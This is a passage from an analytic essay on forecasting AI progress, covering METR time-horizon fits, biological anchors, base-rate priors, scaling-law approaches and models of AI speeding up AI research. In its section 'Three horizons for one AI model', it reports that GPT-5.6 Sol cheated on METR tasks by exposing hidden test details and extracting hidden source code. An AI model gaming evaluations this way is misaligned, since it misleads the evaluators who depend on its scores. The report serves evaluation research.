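The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each part contributes, and the reasoning term is zero for AI models without reasoning training. With a sigmoid for each part, the base part's inflection point falls in November 2024 and the reasoning part's in June 2026. Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of several evenly spaced sigmoids keeps growing fast, though at a falling percentage rate, until the last sigmoid passes its inflection point, and then levels off. So rapid past growth could still be followed by a plateau, unless a new breakthrough adds another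 sigmoid.

They compared five fits by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the fitted horizon and METR's value. METR's values are in minutes, so the square root gives a typical miss in minutes:

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Single sigmoid | 27 | 5 minutes |
| Two parts, sigmoids | 204 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential | 340 | 18 minutes |
| Two parts, flexible splines | 512 | 23 minutes |
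| Two parts, exponentials | 2,875 | 54 minutes |

This table is weak evidence for the sigmoid. Squaring errors in minutes gives nearly all the weight to the newest AI models. A 20% error on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon is 173 minutes, counts about a thousand times as much as a 20% error on the first GPT-4, whose horizon is 5.4 minutes. Predicting a horizon of zero for GPT-4 would add only 2 to a curve's mean squared error. The comparison also favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues fitted it by minimising the error reported in the table, while METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, where equal percentage errors count equally.

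The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers and the exponential two. An exponential is very nearly a sigmoid whose inflection lies far in the future, so on the same data and error measure the best sigmoid can't do noticeably worse. The two-part exponential in the last row of the table can reproduce METR's curve almost exactly if the reasoning term is close to zero, yet its error is eight times as large because Ge and colleagues fitted it to passes and failures on tasks instead of to horizons. They acknowledge that the comparison is not fair and that all the errors are in-sample, meaning measured on the data used to fit each curve. They say they aimed to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make their own forecast.

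Later results are a better test of the fitted sigmoid. A sigmoid's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point. On METR's older task suite, which Ge and colleagues used, OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025, and xAI's Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July. Doubling these values suggests that the curve's ceiling is probably between 3.1 and 3.6 hours.

Claude Opus 4.5, released days after the last AI model in the fit, scored 289 minutes on the same suite, though the lower end of its confidence interval was well below the ceiling. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026 with 11 hours 59 minutes, and METR later estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

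Those last two values come from a newer suite, which had raised GPT-5's score by 55%. Dividing the Opus 4.6 figure by 1.55 to adjust for this still leaves 7.7 hours, twice the ceiling. The figure falls below the ceiling, to about 3.3 hours, only if the same adjustment is applied to METR's lowest re-estimate, 5 hours 9 minutes. No such combination brings the result for Mythos Preview below the ceiling.

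The two-part version is harder to dismiss because it stays close to METR's exponential until July 2026. GPT-5, released on 7 August 2025, scored 138 minutes on the old suite. If that figure had doubled every 196 days from the release date, as in METR's fit, it would have reached about 6.7 hours by the reasoning inflection on 6 June 2026. That suggests a final plateau of around 13 hours, or somewhat more if the base part still had room to grow. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that METR's November 2026 update puts recent AI models, including GPT-6 Astra, at about a work week. That would be roughly three times the plateau, though on a third set of tasks.

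Results that exceed one sigmoid's predicted ceiling don't establish that growth is exponential, because forecasters can refit the sigmoid to those results, which moves its inflection to a later date. Accelerating curves are similarly hard to rule out, because a slightly faster recent pace is enough to keep them plausible.

### How far the measurements themselves can move

All of these fits treat METR's horizons as known, but the horizons are estimates that have become less certain as AI models approach the limit of the tasks. In a March 2026 note, METR examined how its analysis choices affect these estimates. Its suite then had about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours.

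| Source of error | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 either way | Also sensitive |
| Curve relating success to task length | Up to 35% lower for recent AI models | Up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the public tasks | Usually within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 | Lower for most recent AI models |
| Noise in task lengths | Perhaps 30% lower at the frontier, possibly anywhere from 0% to 60% | Perhaps 20% higher |

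METR's published confidence intervals account for the choice of tasks, which METR considers the largest source of error, but not for the other three sources. Most of the re-estimates still fall within those intervals.

The effect of the success curve is the least intuitive. METR's logistic curve has two numbers for each AI model, the 50% horizon and a steepness β, and the 80% horizon follows from them:

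80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

A steep logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks. AI models occasionally fail these tasks, and a failure on a task with a predicted success rate of 99.9% counts heavily against the fit. These failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon.

METR demonstrated this by counting all of Claude Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. Although this change only improved the model's record, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. By the formula above, β rose from about 0.6 to roughly 1.

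METR also tried other success curves on Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizons varied by a factor of about 1.5. It then checked how well each curve predicted groups of similar tasks that it had left out of the fit. The best predictor used the same steepness for all AI models, which suggests that estimating a separate steepness for each model mostly adds noise.

Task lengths are noisy because METR often has to estimate them. In its January 2026 update, METR reported human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. About 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The lengths of the longest tasks are likely to be overestimated, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if its estimate is too high. The best AI models then receive credit for longer work than they did.

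In its March note, METR estimated the size of this effect using a method called SIMEX. It added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. For Claude Opus 4.6, the corrected 50% horizon was 7 hours 38 minutes, or 5 hours 20 minutes using only the private tasks. METR warns against relying on these figures. In one of its simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contain left the horizon anywhere from unchanged to 150% longer.

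At a fixed doubling time of four months, the gap between 11 hours 59 minutes and 5 hours 20 minutes would move a forecast date by less than five months. But the corrections mostly affect the newest AI models, so they also change the apparent growth rate. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 214 minutes in METR's January figures. The published value for Opus 4.6 six months later implies a doubling every 3.4 months, while the noise-corrected value of 7 hours 38 minutes implies a doubling every 5.5 months.

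Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, noted that the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. He concluded that the apparent acceleration in those months could be real or a statistical artefact. The same doubt applies to any superexponential curve that depends on the last few points.

### The doubling time depends on the years in the fit

Forecasters who assume exponential growth still have to choose which years to fit. METR's January update reports doubling times for three different periods on each of its task suites. The last column of the table below shows when the horizon would reach 167 hours, one month of full-time work, if it grew from Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes in November 2025 at the newer suite's doubling time.

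| First year in the fit | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Date of a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | February 2027 |

Changing the first year of data used in the fit moves the forecast date by almost a year and a half. If growth had been exponential at a constant rate, the three doubling times would be the same apart from noise. Instead they fall steadily, which means either that growth has been speeding up or that the growth rate rose around 2024 and then stayed constant. These two explanations lead to different forecasts only at later dates.

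A late starting year captures the current pace better but leaves fewer AI models to estimate it from. An early starting year averages over periods when developers improved their systems in different ways. Ge and colleagues attribute the recent pace to reasoning training and expect it to fade as that training matures. The same results can also fit the view that AI will speed up its own development, in which case the 89-day figure could still fall.

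Part of the change between the suites comes from the tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53, and it doubled the number of long ones. The estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lower early estimates and higher later ones make the trend line steeper, even though the AI models had not changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. It also could not rerun the oldest AI models, so the 197-day figure combines their old estimates with new ones for the rest.

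Results up to April 2026 changed these numbers little. A chart by Poleg, based on METR's results file, gives a doubling time of 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023. For the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, Faisal reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between the estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The longer tasks should make AI models less likely to reach the end of the scale, but they also change what METR is measuring for the third time.

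### Three horizons for one AI model

A decision about scoring can outweigh all of these statistical choices. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public AI model it had tested with the same setup. In some tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code that exposed details of a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

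| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | Further time to a one-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | About 16 months |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | About 5 months |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given | Already past it |

The last column assumes a doubling time of four months. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings, or 18 months of progress at that rate. A forecaster using the first row would expect the one-month horizon in the autumn of 2027, while one using the last row would say that GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached it. The interval in the middle row is even wider than the gap between the estimates, at almost ten doublings, because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several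 of the most informative long tasks.

The three values measure somewhat different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how often the AI model did the work as intended. Counting it as success also includes the model's skill at finding flaws in the test, which may be considerable but is not what the task was meant to measure. METR does not consider any of the three values robust.

It did conclude from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading AI models. This is a reasonable way to judge one AI model, but the judgement is not independent evidence for the trend. If evaluators trust measurements near the trend line more than those far from it, the trend will seem more reliable than it is.

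### What refitting can and cannot settle

The same difficulty appears in data other than task horizons. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew partly on an index combining many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

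dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with several other trend lines. One had a single jump at the arrival of Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, and it also matched the scores well. dprkay accepts that METR's evidence rules out a jump with no change of pace. The remaining disagreement, over how much of the rise was a jump and how much a faster rate, matters more the further ahead a forecast reaches.

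The choice of tasks can affect the estimated time horizon more than the choice of curve. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that, between March and October 2026, the success rate of the company's agents on its own research work rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve through each month's pair of figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. These horizons are far below the work week reported for METR's tasks, but they imply a doubling time of about five months, not much longer than METR's.

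On the same two curves, the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Naam also found slow growth at 80% success in OpenAI's data. Two brackets are very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% points lie well outside them. Still, the calculation shows how one set of results can support claims of both rapid and slow progress, depending on the success rate chosen.

Some research work may not have a useful horizon yet. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November update, AI models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI research depends heavily on this kind of judgement, AI won't be able to do a month of research as soon as its coding horizon reaches one month.

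Very long horizons are hard even to define. In METR's note on the limitations of its original paper, one of the paper's main authors observes that the tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve working with others. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI system can replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or that it can do the whole job alone. No task in the suite he describes involved repeated exchanges with a person, so its results could not show which meaning applies.

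Refitting can show that several curves fit the available results, and it can rule out particular versions, such as a sigmoid with a ceiling below four hours. It can't identify which of the remaining curves is right, because they differ mainly where nobody has measurements. Progress could either speed up or level off, since accelerating curves fit about as well as those that flatten.

A forecaster needs reasons from outside the performance data to choose between the curves. For Ge and colleagues, the choice depends on whether there will be another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning, which they leave to people who know the technology to judge. A forecaster might instead look at what drives progress, such as the supply of computing power, or at how often comparable research efforts have succeeded.

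## Forecasts built on computing power and on historical base rates

Some forecasts use computing power or historical base rates instead of fitting a curve to performance data. Two researchers at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, built detailed models of these kinds. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors model, which is based on computing power, gave about a 78% chance that human-level AI would arrive by 2100. Tom Davidson's 2021 model, which is based on historical base rates, gave a 20% chance.

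### How biological anchors produces a date

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" AI model, one that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. The answer depends on how much computation the training would need with the algorithms of 2020 and how fast that amount becomes affordable.

For the first half, Cotra treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much computation went into "training" it. A guide by Epoch AI describes her six answers. Two of these are the lifetime anchor, which is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, and the evolution anchor, which is the computation all nervous systems have performed since the first neurons. The evolution figure assumes that about 10²¹ creatures were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode worm.

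Three neural network anchors assume that the AI model does about as much computation per second of thought as a brain. They multiply this by the amount of experience the model needs in training, which depends on the feedback time, meaning how much experience is needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Cotra called the feedback time the "effective horizon length", but it describes training and is not METR's task time horizon. It runs from one second to 17 minutes for the short anchor, up to 12 days for the medium one and up to 32 years for the long one. The genome anchor also starts from the brain's computation per second, but gives the model only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes.

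Cotra adjusted some of these figures by judgement. She raised the lifetime anchor from about 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁸, partly because human technology is usually less efficient than nature. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that all six anchors are far too low.

For the second half, she assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. The price of computation would halve every two and a half years or so, and better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years. Taking two and a half years for the algorithms, these rates add up:

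doublings per year = 1/2 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5 = 1.3

That means effective compute grows about 2.5-fold a year. A simplified version of the model shows what this growth implies for each anchor. Suppose that the largest affordable run in 2025 is equivalent to 10²⁷ operations with 2020 algorithms, and that spending reaches its limit in 2040, after which growth slows to 0.8 doublings a year. (Both figures are illustrative.) Reaching the medium anchor takes log₂(3 × 10³⁴ ÷ 10²⁷), or 24.8, doublings. The first 19.5 take until 2040, and the other 5.3 take almost seven years.

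| Anchor | Operations needed (median) | Cotra's weight | Date in the simplified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2028 |
| Neural network, short feedback | 10³² | 15% | 2038 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2041 |
| Neural network, medium feedback | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2047 |
| Neural network, long feedback | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2057 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2074 |
| None of these | higher | 10% | later or never |

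The weighted median of these dates is 2047. Cotra's full model gives 2052 because it uses a wide distribution around each anchor and includes other limits on growth.

The dates span almost half a century, so most of the structural uncertainty is in the weights, which Cotra set by judgement. The choice between short and long feedback alone moves the date by 19 years, and Cotra considered the feedback time the largest source of uncertainty in the model. Karnofsky explains in *Forecasting transformative AI* that it is hard to settle because an AI model might learn a long task by practising a much shorter one. Writing an essay takes hours, but a model might learn to do it by practising adding one good sentence to an unfinished essay. It is unknown whether scientific research breaks down in the same way.

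The extreme anchors affect the range far more than the median. In a simplified model that reduces each of Cotra's six anchors to its median requirement, the lifetime and evolution anchors together have a sixth of her total weight but account for 71% of the variance between anchors. Removing both leaves the median at 2047. But the lifetime anchor supplies the model's entire chance of an arrival before 2038, so someone who discards both anchors as far-fetched also discards those early dates.

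One reviewer of the draft objected to averaging anchors that contradict each other. If the anchors were all measurements of one quantity, the usual Bayesian method would be to multiply their distributions, which would give a result somewhere between them. The reply was that the anchors are rival hypotheses about what the first transformative AI will need, and since at most one can be right, a weighted average is the appropriate way to combine them.

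Even a correct estimate of the computation required would not establish when the AI will arrive. Developers might lack the data or training methods to use that computation, or they might find a method that needs less of it. Karnofsky reports that Cotra expected her model to be too aggressive for the next few years and too conservative more than 50 years out.

### Counting years of failure

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) deliberately left out everything known about how AI works. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and had heard only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody had yet built AGI.

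Laplace's rule of succession gives one answer. After 64 failed years, from 1956 to 2019, the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%. But the same rule would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which no sensible observer would have believed. Davidson therefore generalised it:

chance of success in the next trial = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

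Here the chance of success in the first trial is 1 in N, n is the number of failures so far, and a larger v means that failures lower the estimate more slowly. Laplace's rule has N = 2 and v = 1.

Davidson's central choice for N is 300, with v still at 1. After 64 failures, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364. To find the chance of no success in the next 16 years, multiply the yearly chances of failure:

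363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator, which gives a 95.8% chance of no AGI by 2036 and so a 4.2% chance of AGI by then. The chance of AGI is about 9% if N is 100 and 1.5% if N is 1,000.

Most of this pessimism comes from the starting guess. Sixty-four years of failure only reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. Davidson based the guess on loose comparisons, including one with 11 ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields set out to build. Their median completion time was 75 years. He called all these arguments fairly weak.

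The definition of a trial matters almost as much. Davidson also defined a trial as a fixed percentage increase in the total number of researcher-years spent on AI, or in the computation used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing fast, so many such trials would take place by 2036. His estimates for that year rise accordingly:

| What counts as a trial | Central estimate | High first-trial chance | High first-trial chance, counting from 2000 |
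|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| Growth in researcher-years | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Growth in computation | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson gave equal initial weight to the three definitions and 10% to the possibility that AGI is impossible. These weights produced his overall estimate of 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

The model is hard to apply today because it doesn't account for how close AI systems are to the goal. With calendar years as trials, the chance of reaching it in the next year fell from 1 in 364 at the start of 2020 to 1 in 370 at the start of 2026, while METR's 50% task time horizon grew from seconds to hours. Davidson meant the result as a starting point for forecasters to update with other evidence, so quoting it as a finished forecast leaves out a step he considered necessary.

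### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach keeps most of Cotra's calculation but no longer uses biology to estimate how much training computation is required. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) derives that requirement from scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how an AI model's prediction errors shrink as developers train it with more computation.

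The derivation starts with a trained judge who reads a text and tries to tell whether a person or an AI model wrote it. The closer the AI model's predictions are to human writing, the more text the judge needs. In a simplified version, each word gives the judge an amount of evidence ε, and the judge needs a total of E to decide. The AI model then passes as human for K = E ÷ ε words. If ε falls with training computation C as C^(−α), the required computation grows as

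C ∝ K^(1/α)

With an illustrative α of 0.15, passing as human for ten times as many words takes almost five million times as much computation. With an α of 0.20, it takes 100,000 times as much. A small change in the fitted exponent α therefore greatly changes the computation required.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett describes the result as an upper bound on the difficulty of the task, because an AI system can be better than people at research while being easy to tell apart from them. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) more precisely calls the output a conditional forecast of an upper bound, since it holds only if the scaling laws do. If they do, a date calculated from it is closer to a latest date than to a central estimate.

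An interactive version by Epoch AI combines this requirement with trends in investment, hardware prices and algorithms. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the default inputs give a median of 2036 and a 70% chance by 2050. Those defaults extrapolate from past trends and were not the considered view of Epoch AI's staff.

### How Epoch AI weighted the models around 2022

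Before building the Direct Approach, Epoch AI asked eight of its staff how much they trusted each of five published models. The table shows the average weight they gave each model and that model's probability of transformative AI or AGI.

| Model | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | 0.28 |
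| Economic phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | 0.16 |
| Count of research insights | 4% | 8% | 15% | 0.03 |
| Whole brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 0.03 |
| Weighted average | 8% | 27% | 54% | |

The phase transition model is based on how often the world economy has switched to a faster mode of growth. The insights model estimates what share of the necessary discoveries researchers have already made, and the emulation model estimates when they could copy a human brain in software.

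Cotra's and Davidson's models give almost the same probability for 2030, but their probabilities for 2050 differ by a factor of four. The team's weighted average has a median of 2089, a date that depends heavily on who sets the weights. Two members who had read the same five models gave biological anchors weights of 0.14 and 0.83. Applying their weights to the table gives a 16% chance by 2050 for the first member and about 40% for the second.

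The team also averaged five judgement-based forecasts, which gave a median of 2045, more than 40 years earlier than the average of the models. The forecasters evidently relied on something most of the models left out, probably the recent progress in machine learning. These weights predate ChatGPT, and few people would assign them today.

### Why the date of 2052 came to look late

In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In February 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed her original model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* He credits it with correctly predicting that computing power would drive AI progress, but no longer finds a date in the 2050s plausible, since most current forecasts range from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He is comparing the model with newer forecasts, because the event itself has not happened. Cotra's model also gave a 10% chance that the event would happen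 by 2031, which is still possible.

The inputs, however, can be checked, and Alexander relies on a 2025 reassessment in which John Crox compared them with Epoch AI's later measurements. Cotra, and Davidson in a 2023 model that built on hers, had expected effective compute to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. They came fairly close on spending and hardware prices. They expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, however, and the measured gain was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, this difference accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between expected and actual growth in effective compute.

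Cotra wrote that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mainly on a study of six image-recognition systems from 2012 to 2019, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two to three years because she expected slower progress on a transformative model than on a narrow test that researchers can optimise for directly. Alexander thinks the old test instead understated progress, because researchers had already made the easy improvements on it, while AI at the frontier had more room to improve. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, cites estimated halving times of 8, 6 and 7.5 months for language models.

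The table shows how much the simplified model's results depend on the halving time. Only the halving time from 2020 onwards varies, so faster halving also raises the 2025 starting point.

| Halving time from better algorithms | Short feedback | Medium feedback | Long feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 months (Cotra's middle value) | 2038 | 2047 | 2057 |
| 16 months (the image study) | 2034 | 2039 | 2046 |
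| 7.5 months (language models) | 2029 | 2033 | 2036 |

For the medium anchor, Cotra's adjustment to the image study delayed the date by eight years, and relying on that study instead of the later estimates would account for another six. The faster rate also makes the choice of anchor matter less. The short and long anchors differ by a factor of 100,000 in every row, but the gap between their dates shrinks from 19 years to 7.

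Crox's own rerun of Davidson's 2023 model gives a date of about 2030. The result depends on both the changed growth rates and a lower computing requirement, which Crox adopted because tests and surveys suggested that AI could already automate perhaps 1% to 10% of AI research tasks. Alexander's summary leaves out the lower requirement, so it makes the growth rates look more decisive than they were.

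Two years after the model appeared, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised it for using single values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency. In the simplified model, the 30-month halving time gives a 5% chance of transformative AI before 2035. If the three halving times in the table are equally likely, the chance is 28%, and the median moves from 2047 to 2039. Admitting more uncertainty about this input would therefore have made early dates more probable. But the evidence Cotra cited in 2020 ran from 13 to 36 months, so a distribution confined to that range would have missed all three later estimates.

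### Disputes over what went wrong

In a reply on LessWrong the same month, the author rejected Alexander's view that AI progress had followed a single smooth path, and credited much of the recent speed-up to reasoning systems, which do extra computation while answering. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. On this account, the model failed because it could not represent the way AI changed.

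Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had predicted something similar in late 2021. He argued that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones before then. Alexander accepts the logic but thinks reasoning was too small a change to count as a new paradigm in a model that covers twelve orders of magnitude. One commenter on the reply added that using more computation each time a system runs soon costs more than hiring people, so it cannot replace larger training runs for long.

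Another objection came from a commenter on Alexander's review, who suspected that social pressure had more or less fixed Cotra's conclusion in advance. The commenter argued that if Cotra had assumed faster algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else until the date looked reasonable again. Alexander answered that she had little freedom in choosing the rate, since hardly any other studies of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter pointed out that Cotra's 2022 update shortened her forecast through about five changes, none of which was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress, so the model did have room for adjustment.

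Neither side can prove its case from the published model, because honest estimation and unconscious adjustment would both produce a reasonable-looking date. A better test is to collect the inputs from people who are not responsible for the conclusion. The Forecasting Research Institute did something close to this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, where superforecasters predicted hardware prices, spending and algorithmic efficiency. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reports that Cotra's model gives a median of about 2090 with those predictions and her own computing requirements. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the probability by 2050 at about 20%.

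The superforecasters did not believe this output either. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the model's probability of about 35% by 2070 with the 3.75% that the median superforecaster gave when asked directly. They had not chosen inputs to match their conclusion, but their inputs were still much too slow. Forecasting the inputs separately from the conclusion therefore removes one source of bias but does not make the inputs accurate.

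### A wrong number or a wrong equation

Judged by the arithmetic alone, Cotra's main error was in one parameter, the rate of algorithmic progress. With the same equations, a faster rate moves the medium anchor's forecast from 2047 to 2033, and other inputs can move the full model's median to as late as 2090.

The structure still contributed to the error, because the model uses a single rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander reports that the measured rate varies by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks. If so, Cotra could not have found the right rate for frontier AI in any study of image recognition.

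The same assumption makes a structural error hard to detect from later data. Open Philanthropy explains that Davidson's 2023 model counts every kind of algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute, and assumes that AGI comes from improving current methods instead of discovering new ones. A forecaster can then describe reasoning training as faster algorithmic progress, and the equation will fit equally well whether the gain continues every year or happens only once. Those two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

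We can now start testing the anchors against evidence. Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations in 2020. Training compute that grows 10.7 times a year from there passes 10²⁸, the lifetime anchor's median, in 2025. Transformative AI did not follow, so some of that anchor's weight should move to the others. The same growth would reach the medium anchor in 2031 and the long one in 2034, if spending can keep rising that fast.

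Alexander also uses METR's results to rule out the shortest feedback times, because AI systems can already do tasks that take people seconds but have not become transformative. This inference is weaker, because task length and feedback time are different. Karnofsky's essay example shows how training with short feedback times could still produce systems that can do long tasks.

### Models that share their parts

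Many models based on computing power derive from the same earlier work, so agreement between them is less reassuring than it would be if their errors were independent. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) traces the approach to Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicted AGI for 2010 from the brain's operations per second and in 1999 moved the date to 2040. The computing requirement in both Davidson's 2023 model and GATE, a later economic model from Epoch AI, comes from the biological anchors method. If that requirement is wrong, all three models are wrong in the same direction, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

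A review posted under Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that all AI forecasts should be variations on her framework and that averaging it with unrelated methods was a mistake. For instance, a forecaster who thinks data are scarcer than computing power could enter a higher requirement and a different rate of improvement. Sharing a framework makes disagreements easier to locate, since two people can compare their inputs one by one, but it also makes every forecast depend on the same equation.

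Comparing models that share some parts can still show which part causes a disagreement. The Direct Approach differs from biological anchors mainly in how it sets the computing requirement, though it also uses newer data. With each model's default inputs, the median is 2036 for the Direct Approach and about 2050 for biological anchors. With inputs from the same superforecasters, the medians are 2065 and about 2090. The different requirement and newer data together therefore shift the median by roughly 15 to 25 years, while the superforecasters' inputs delay it by about 30 to 40 years in either model.

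Davidson's semi-informative priors are a more independent check, because they use neither brain comparisons nor scaling laws. Their probability for 2030 was close to the one from biological anchors, which was some evidence that the early probability did not depend on one method. However, both models left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. When Davidson added that feedback to the biological anchors framework in 2023, the median moved from 2053 to 2043.

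## Forecasts that model AI speeding up AI research

Better AI systems do more of the research that improves them, so progress can speed up even if a company adds no staff or chips. This feedback brought Davidson's median ten years forward. Whether progress keeps speeding up depends on how fast further improvements get harder to find.

### One number that decides the shape of growth

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much useful work a fixed stock of chips can do with it, and let R be all the research effort so far. Suppose every doubling of R produces r doublings of S, where r is the return on research. Then S = R^r.

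If AI does all the research and the stock of chips stays the same, software that is twice as good does twice as much research per month. R then grows at a speed proportional to S, which gives the feedback equation:

speed of improvement in S ∝ S^(2 − 1/r)

The effect is easier to see in doubling times. Each doubling of S needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the doubling before it, but the research runs twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes b times as long as the last, where

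b = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

The table shows how long it takes S to double repeatedly if the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Each doubling takes | 5 doublings | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | Infinity |
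|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8% longer | 5.9 years | 14.5 years | 46 years | Never |
| 1.0 | The same time | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | Never |
| 1.1 | 6% less time | 4.4 years | 7.7 years | 11.7 years | 16.4 years |

After five doublings, the software is 32 times as good and the top and bottom rows are only a year and a half apart. After twenty, they are 34 years apart. A forecaster would need to know r to within a few per cent to choose between the rows, and nobody has measured it that precisely.

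Real research also needs computing power for experiments and, for now, people. If AI writes code twice as fast but researchers still wait just as long for experiments to finish, research speeds up by much less than a factor of two. Adding chips speeds up research, and can keep progress going even when r is below 1.

### The model behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project published two forecasting models with its *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025. Both estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler model extended METR's trend.

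The simulation started from an 80% task time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, gave 45% weight to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. He gave another 45% to exponential growth and 10% to slower growth. The simulation drew most of the other numbers at random from ranges, such as an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months for the doubling time.

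The forecasters disagreed about how long a horizon a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central value was 10 years of work, and Nikola Jurkovic's was a month and a half. The next table uses the central doubling time to show how many months it would take to reach each threshold, counting a month of work as 167 hours.

| Reduction in each doubling time | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) | Infinity |
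|---|---|---|---|
| None (exponential) | 45 | 73 | Never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% (the model's value) | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

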